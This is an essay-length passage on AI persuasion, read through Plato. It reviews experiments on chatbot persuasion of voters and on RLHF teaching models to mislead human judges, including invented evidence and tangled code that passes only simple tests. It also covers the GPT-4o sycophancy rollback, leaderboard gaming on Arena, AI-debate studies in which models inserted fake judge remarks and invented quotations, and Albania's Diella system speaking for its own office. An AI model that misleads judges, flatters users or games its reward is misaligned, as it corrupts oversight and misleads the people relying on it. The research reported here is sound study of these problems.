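The students in Jones's first experiment were worse at judging an adviser's motives than its accuracy. Those who had met a consistently wrong adviser realised that it was often wrong, but thought honest errors and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations. They would not be able to tell Plato's cook from the man who sells a donkey as a horse. Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the listener was the tactic most closely associated with success, which supports Plato more than the policy experiments do. It also raises a concern about models that developers train on people's approval. But the advisers did not flatter at random, and may have flattered listeners who were already agreeing with them.

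### From policies to candidates

The experiment closest to choosing a ruler, as opposed to changing one's mind about a tax or a physics problem, is *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) explains that more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The model raised support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that effect remained a month later. The initial effect was larger than that of a typical political advertisement, but much smaller than the 9.4 points that the average chatbot achieved on British policies.

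The conversations were more persuasive when they dealt with a candidate's policies than with personality, unlike the snap judgements people make from photographs. In the United States, Canada and Poland, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but the warning did not fully protect them.

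How much such persuasion matters depends on when people vote. In September 2026, five to ten months after the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the listeners for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Persuasion would therefore have its full effect on an assembly that voted straight after the speeches, as the Athenians did, but hardly any on an election ten months later. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

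People may also change their opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on what people do. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, that research also showed that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. Their own final experiment tested a much smaller decision than choosing a government. They gave listeners £1 and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. An AI that described what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the professional canvassers raised it by 7. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

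The listeners in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers or students typing to strangers, and conversations in the contests with debaters typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long talking to a campaign chatbot without being paid. Friends, colleagues and politicians with a long record might also do better against AI than strangers did. None of the persuaders asked for power, and in the policy experiments they argued for whatever position they had been given, so even one who made only true claims could have been arguing for a bad policy.

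## AI systems trained and ranked by approval

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, researchers told the AI to persuade. A model can also become more convincing without anyone asking for it, because developers train models partly on answers people approve of, and companies advertise how many people prefer their models.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps:

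1. People read two answers to the same question and say which is better.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It can then score any new answer.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

In the first step, developers want people to prefer correct answers, but people can only prefer answers that look correct to them. How much this matters depends on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 60 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Overall approval is then 50 per cent. If the model were always right, approval would rise to 60 per cent. If it were still right only half the time but argued for its wrong answers well enough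 that people approved 65 per cent of them, approval would rise to 62.5 per cent. Training on approval would therefore favour better arguments for wrong answers over perfect accuracy.

With better judges, the model gains most by being right. If they approve 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent raises approval from 52.5 to 95 per cent.

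### Unintended sophistry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF leads models to mislead real human judges. They called this "unintended sophistry" because nobody instructs the model to mislead.

The study had two tasks. In the first, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, another small model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The problems had an average of 34 tests each. Each test runs the program on a sample input and checks the result.

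Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers about passages, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. For each task, they assessed the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer. The freelancers could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, and an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. The students had 10 minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

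For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI models. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

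| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

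The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the judges found the evidence invented after RLHF more convincing. The earlier version sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained version argued for the same answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also faulty, passing 58.3 per cent of the full set, but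 it was clearly organised and the student could easily find the fault.

### What the model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded and not on whether it was true.

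During training, the model saw only the beginning of the passage, cut off at about a tenth of the average length. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged that about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each chose one letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. A model that gives the same letter whatever the question can raise its score only by arguing better.

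They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer version of Llama that could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They tried this only with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

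Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing passages entirely explain why the original model's score rose while its accuracy fell. But when they removed the passages again and kept the newer model and new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the score rose. The missing passages explain why the model could not learn to be accurate, but the original model or its instructions must also have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

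The original researchers replied that they had made the reward models imperfect on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they said popular training software often cuts texts short. The first author added that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either. But those judges had other help, including a tool that confirmed quotations.

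The critics are right that this was not a standard way to train a model. A judge who cannot check everything is realistic, but a developer would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence of how often commercial RLHF produces sophistry. The programming results are less doubtful because the model received most problems in full, although the software cut off roughly a third of the descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

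The experiment still shows that real people approved many more wrong answers after RLHF, even with the passage in front of them. The flaws in the training make the experiment more like Plato's case. Gorgias's orator knows no medicine and neither does the assembly, so the assembly can choose between him and the doctor only by how well they speak. Once both the model and the reward model could read the passage, training made the model more accurate.

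### A flattering update

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. In the best-known case, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after four days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them.

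OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several rewards in training, including rewards for correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But a small group of trial users liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users, much as the children's jury preferred the cook's treats to the doctor's warnings. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

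This is a company's early account of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up button contributed. The episode counts partly against Plato, because users began complaining within days. People can recognise heavy flattery, but they may not notice an invented quotation until someone looks it up.

### Rankings decided by votes

Approval also helps decide which models people hear about. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that voters will prefer one to the other. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss.

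Small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* ("Ranking of AI Models"), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in August 2026 with 1508 points, while OpenAI's highest-ranked model was eighteenth with 1482. With a 26-point gap, voters would prefer the leader only about 54 per cent of the time.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but the model Meta released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).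 They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release, and that a few favoured companies could do this and publish only their best score. Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody designs a model to please voters. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. In the August 2026 table, that would be most of the gap between first and eighteenth place.

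Singh and colleagues also found that increasing the site's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test made from similar questions. The model could have learned voters' tastes, or it could have learned to answer the kinds of question they ask, which would be a real gain. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, though they disclose this.

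Arena's staff have tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, estimates how models would rank without any advantage from length, headings, lists or bold type. It treats a difference in each of these features as an extra competitor with its own score. Length had by far the strongest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

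Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and the experimental Llama 4 model fell in the ranking once they corrected for style and tone. But length still had more than five times the effect of any tone, and emojis made almost no difference on their own. Voters seem to reward length more than a positive tone, much as the number of claims mattered more than the kind of appeal in the persuasion experiments.

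The correction may go too far, because an answer that explains its reasoning is often both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

By 2026 companies were treating votes as one measure among several. Arena had added a factuality score, based on verifying the checkable claims in each answer, and it publishes a range of possible ranks for each model as well as a single position. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking by votes that corrects for the length, formatting and loading time of answers. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* ("The AI Platform Arena Reaches a Valuation of 3.1 Billion") reports that Arena has also begun to rank models on faults such as claiming to have finished tasks they had not. Arena, which began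 as a university research project, now sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks, so it has a reason to keep them as customers, although a ranking that nobody trusted would be of little use to them.

### How far models resemble Plato's cook

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is close to what Plato called a knack. The keeper in the *Republic* learns from experience which sounds calm his beast. Similarly, the third step of RLHF adjusts a model towards the kinds of answers that have scored well, whether or not they are true.

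Unlike Plato's cook, an AI model has a developer who can choose what to reward. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the judges' approval of wrong answers increased much less than in the earlier experiment. In the passage task, however, the judges often said they were unsure, because the model had not been trained to explain its answers well. Gorgias's brother, a doctor, likewise could not persuade some patients to accept his treatment. A developer who wants people to act on correct answers must also train the model to explain them, and can do so without rewarding it for defending wrong ones.

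Incomplete automatic checks can also leave a gap between score and quality. The reward for programs in the main experiment involved no human approval, yet the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. The gap depends on how much of the task the check covers, whether a person or a computer carries it out.

Developers can check whether a program sorts a list correctly or whether a quotation appears in a story, but no check could have fully settled whether Athens should sail to Sicily. For such advice, developers can reward a model for getting the checkable facts right and for following written principles, as OpenAI says it does. Somebody still has to judge whether the advice is good, and if that person knows no more about Sicily than the Athenians did, the comparison with the cook holds.

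## Experiments with AI systems arguing before a judge

A person who cannot check an AI system's advice might still learn from a second system that tries to refute it. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Milgrom and Roberts showed that speakers with opposed interests can inform even a naive listener if nobody lies. AI systems can lie, so debate works only if an opponent can expose a lie in a way the judge understands.

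### The proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for training models:

1. Two systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each towards whatever wins.

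Once training is over, developers can use the answers without holding a debate.

Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the systems, says Alaska, and Bob, the other, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge doesn't need to know about passports in advance, but must be able to settle the last point in dispute. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because dropping Alaska would concede that Bali was better. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument and stays short, however many considerations bear on the choice.

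The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, training systems to win will also train them to be truthful, so persuasiveness and accuracy will rise together.

Debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they show. Debating how a coin landed, for example, is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In a first small test, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to recognise it. They could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

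### Stories the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in early experiments with human debaters, debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters. They used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

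| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by having them draft up to 16 arguments and present the one that another model predicted a judge would like most. Hackenburg's team used a similar method on chatbots that argued alone, and it made their claims less accurate. In debate, the method made the judges' verdicts more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. Making a single adviser more persuasive led judges to more wrong answers. So whether persuasive speakers help or harm an audience can depend on whether anyone argues against them.

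The quotation tool probably explains part of this success, and few audiences have anything like it. Khan's team told judges to trust only verified quotations, and a debater defending the right answer could usually find better ones.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, though they admit that the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Debate clearly beat an unaided judge only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and even there, letting the judge read the text worked better. On the other tasks the gain was small or absent. Much of the benefit in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts rather than exposing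 bad reasoning.

Kenton's team also let the speakers choose which answer to defend, as real advisers do. A speaker arguing alone convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. Adding an opponent made the judge reject wrong choices much more often and right ones only a little more often.

### Judges who start with wrong beliefs

An audience may hold false beliefs as well as lack knowledge, like Phaedrus in Socrates' example, who thinks a horse is the tame animal with the longest ears. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3 points.

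In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 participants on obscure scientific and technical subjects and made sure that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser made no reliable difference. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because each question had only two possible answers, and a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50 per cent.

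Among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before answering did not improve accuracy.

AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent, but that of Google's much smaller Gemma fell from 72 to 48. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority tended to give in. They abandoned a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so discussion helped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a model with a dominant tone or a well-organised style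 can lead others into a plausible mistake. Carro's figures suggest a simpler cause in these panels, that judges follow the majority.

### Debates won by style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can win by presentation even when an opponent replies. In each debate, two AI systems accused different suspects in a detective story, one of whom was the real culprit. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or keep returning to an early claim, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was the culprit.

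On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect persisted even though the other side always had the chance to answer. Only 30 per cent of participants who read a rewritten debate could tell which side the researchers had altered. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any one technique. Its results may also overstate what an ordinary debater could do, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

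The judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the false one did. This evidence is weaker because there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the truth came first may have been easier. A more useful finding for audiences is that judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons.

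Liu's team told the debaters to use these techniques. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that models also learn such tricks without instruction. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. When it had no opponent in debate, the model learned to insert fake remarks from the judge into its answers. About 90 per cent of its answers contained them 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge approved more and more answers while fewer were correct.

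Adding a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution largely prevented this. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when an answer key replaced the judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on.

The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it wrote at such length that it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. When the critic had a limit but the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and put its accusations in capital letters, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge, though the solver also started making accusations and using capitals. Kenton's team concludes that training by debate will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the models can do.

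A critic also doesn't help if the judge accepts its objections without checking them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles and found that a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the experiments in which a confident adviser made people less willing to pay for feedback.

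It is also unclear whether AI systems find lying harder than telling the truth. In one-sided conversations, Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth significantly helped human persuaders but not AI ones. However, people assigned to argue for the truth succeeded about as often when they had got the question wrong themselves (57 per cent) as when they had got it right (55 per cent). So an audience may not need a sincere expert on the right side, as long as someone has to argue for it.

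### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a debater who knows that an argument is wrong may be unable to show where the error is. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* describes trials in which dishonest human debaters could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her thousand statements is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If only one statement is false and the judge has time to check only one, Bob has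 a one in a thousand chance of picking the right one. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so even close questioning would not reveal it.

If the judge accepts any argument that Bob can't fault, Alice can win with a false claim, but if the judge rejects every argument too long to check, honest debaters lose whenever the truth is complicated. A case for invading Sicily could likewise rest on a hundred assumptions about winds, allies and supplies that all look reasonable, even though one of them is badly wrong.

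The 2025 paper's remedy is to let Bob give probabilities instead of naming the false step. He might say that each of the thousand statements is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, which means he expects one error in total. To beat him, Alice must pick a statement whose probability he has misjudged. Since she cannot tell the false statement from the others, she has no better chance than he does, and her argument no longer wins merely because it is long. The proof assumes that an honest argument is stable, meaning small errors in the probabilities of its steps do not change its conclusion. Many real arguments are not stable, since a single doubtful step can make a plan fail.

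Other theorists have tried to reduce the judge's work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a form of debate with cross-examination. One debater commits to a claim at every step of a long calculation, and the other can dispute any step. The judge then has to settle only the disputed claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) how much of a debate a judge must read if both sides play perfectly. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 binary digits of the transcript. This result assumes that the opponents would find any flaw, so it does not help with errors that neither side can locate.

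### Whether citizens could use debate to choose a ruler

Khan's judges had verified quotations and judged questions with known answers, and the debaters were equally able because each model argued against a copy of itself. An election meets only some of these conditions. Voters can check parts of a candidate's record almost as reliably as a quotation, but they can't check what the candidate will do in a future war. Candidates also differ in talent, training and money, so the one with the better case may be a much worse speaker.

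A rival candidate often meets Elasky's first condition, because he knows more about his opponent's failures than voters do. The second is harder to meet, because voters have little reason to check his accusations.

Like the question about the holiday, "Who should rule?" has no answer key. The holiday debate still worked because the judge could say which destination he preferred once he knew about the passport. Citizens may similarly know that they would rather have full granaries than a conquered island, without knowing which candidate would give them either. Debate could help them judge what each candidate would deliver, at least where the evidence is public. It could not settle whether they were right to prefer the granaries, and Plato thought that citizens' preferences were the problem.

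Plato's children's court is a debate, which the doctor loses by relying on a claim that the children cannot check. A better debater would have asked which of them had been sick after the cook's last feast. That question could win over even a jury of children, but only if the sickness had come soon enough for them to connect it with the food.

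## AI systems presented as fit to hold office

In the debate experiments, AI systems defended answers to quiz questions and puzzles. In September 2025 the Albanian government showed parliament an AI system arguing for its own place in government.

### Diella's appointment

Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* ("Albanian Minister Created with AI to Fight Corruption").

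That September, Edi Rama, who was about to begin his fourth term as prime minister, gave Diella a second role. He promised that it would manage and award all public contracts and make tenders completely free of corruption, according to Reporter's *Ράμα: Διόρισε ρομπότ - υπουργό* ("Rama: He Appointed a Robot Minister"). The government did not explain how people would supervise Diella or stop anyone from manipulating it.

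Rama's case for Diella was mainly about motives. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) ("Court Adventures for the First AI Minister") quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and is not afraid of reprisals, whereas fair dealing is hard in a country of cousins. The argument is serious because an official without relatives would lack one common reason for awarding a contract to the wrong firm.

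The president's decree was more cautious than the announcement. Diella has no separate entry in the Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet. Instead, Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry called Diella.

### Three minutes in parliament

On 18 September Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he explained Diella could address parliament only during his speech because the decree had made it one of his responsibilities. Diella, shown as a woman in traditional dress, then spoke for three minutes from two large screens.

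*Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes Diella's main argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability, transparency and service without discrimination. Diella claimed to embody these values at least as strictly as its human colleagues. It admitted having no citizenship, but said it had no personal ambition or interests either. According to Koha, Diella also said that being called unconstitutional had hurt it, though only for the sake of the citizens it had served, and that the real danger to constitutions had always been inhumane decisions by people in power.

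Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They accused the government of using Diella to hide corruption but, as Semini notes, did not explain how. They boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Diella's speech probably made no difference to the result, because Rama's Socialists already had a majority. Rama had also appointed Diella before anyone in parliament heard it speak, so the episode is poor evidence that audiences choose persuasive rulers.

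Neither Semini nor Koha identifies who wrote the speech. Rama's staff may have written it, or a language model may have drafted it from their instructions. Either way, Rama chose to present it to parliament during his own speaking time, so it is best treated as a statement by his government.

### Checking the speech's arguments

An argument can be sound no matter who wrote it, and readers can check several of the speech's claims without trusting its author.

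The claim about flesh and blood can be checked against the constitution, which is public. It allows only people who could be elected to parliament to become ministers, and only citizens can be elected, even if it does not mention chromosomes. The speech included an admission that Diella was not a citizen, which gave opponents a better argument than the one the speech answered.

The claim to have no personal interests is probably true in the sense that Diella has no relatives to favour and does not want money. But a system without interests can still serve the interests of whoever controls it. If an official writes the conditions for a road contract so that only his friend's firm qualifies, a perfectly impartial system will choose that firm every time, and its impartiality will make the result look fair. Rama's argument therefore depends on who sets the conditions, supplies the data and can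 change the software, none of which the speech covered.

The claim that people, not machines, have endangered constitutions is historically accurate, but it is not evidence that machines would be safe in office, because no machine had previously had the chance to do such harm.

Nobody could check the claim that criticism had hurt Diella. The claim is also somewhat inconsistent with Diella having no personal interests, even though the hurt was said to be on behalf of citizens. It was probably meant to make the opposition seem unkind.

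The remaining claim, to serve the public at least as strictly as human ministers, is the most important, and only a record could support it. Diella had a record as an assistant, and the speech cited 36,000 stamped documents it had helped people obtain. But finding the right form for a pensioner is a different task from detecting a rigged tender, so this record is weak evidence for the claim, just as Cleon's success at Pylos was weak evidence that he could command an army in the north.

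A better test would have been easy to arrange. Suppose investigators had examined 100 old tenders and found that 10 were rigged. They could give the system the original documents without the findings. If it flagged eight of the rigged tenders and nine of the honest ones, it would have caught most of the fraud, but just over half of its warnings would have been false alarms. Members of parliament could compare those figures with human auditors' results without understanding how the software worked.

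### The people behind the avatar

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an actress with a forty-year career. She agreed to let the state use them for the e-Albania assistant but says she never agreed to their use for a minister. Ta Nea reports that she is suing for €1 million and that people in the street now call her Diella and think she belongs to the government. By March 2026 a Tirana court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed Bisha's case to proceed. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός* ("Actress Sues Rama") reports that her contract ran out at the end of 2025 and quotes a government spokeswoman who called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

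A photograph of a candidate at least shows the person who would govern. But citizens can't learn anything about the software from Diella's appearance, which the government could change without affecting any decisions.

In December 2025, during an investigation into public contracts, a court ordered house arrest for the director of the agency that built Diella and for her deputy. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) ("Corruption Scandal Touches Diella, the Minister Created with AI") reports that the agency was still under investigation in September 2026 over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* ("Albania: The Diella Scam, an AI to Hide Corruption"), calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

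The investigation does not establish guilt, and nothing in the allegations shows that Diella itself favoured a bidder. But the allegations concern people who would have been able to alter the system, and a system that cannot take bribes offers little protection if its makers take them.

### How things stand

Thirty-nine opposition members asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama powers the constitution does not provide for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026), and the decrees remain in force.

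The court published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* ("Rejection of the Request to Annul 'Diella': Constitutional Court Publishes Its Decision") summarises them. The court found that Diella is a software platform for processing procurement data, that it has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and that it never became a member of the cabinet. The rules on who may be a minister therefore did not apply to it. The court added that officials remain responsible for anything they do with AI, that people must supervise AI systems, and that it must be possible to suspend these systems if someone may have tampered with the data.

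Two judges disagreed with the decision and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) ("Constitutional Court Rejects the Request to Annul the Decrees on the Virtual Minister").

The government won its case because Diella is not a minister, although the speech to parliament had argued that it could be one. The court did not have to decide whether a machine could ever hold the office. But by insisting on a responsible official, it weakened the speech's main argument, that Diella embodied values such as accountability. Accountability requires someone whom a court can fine or voters can dismiss, and switching off a program does not punish anyone.

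Rama now describes Diella in similar terms. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. When he later announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the whole process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that this was contrary to what people had heard at the beginning.

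Rama's public claims have changed more than the legal position has, because the decree made him responsible from the start. In a more recent video, the Diella avatar presented a reform of public procurement and said that it had handled over 3 million interactions and helped to issue more than 160,000 stamped documents, according to 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella Presents the New Model of Centralised Procurement"). It described its task as contributing to the reform, a much smaller role than awarding every contract. The figures again came from its work as an assistant and don't measure how many rigged tenders it has caught or how often its advice was wrong.

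### Two candidates for election

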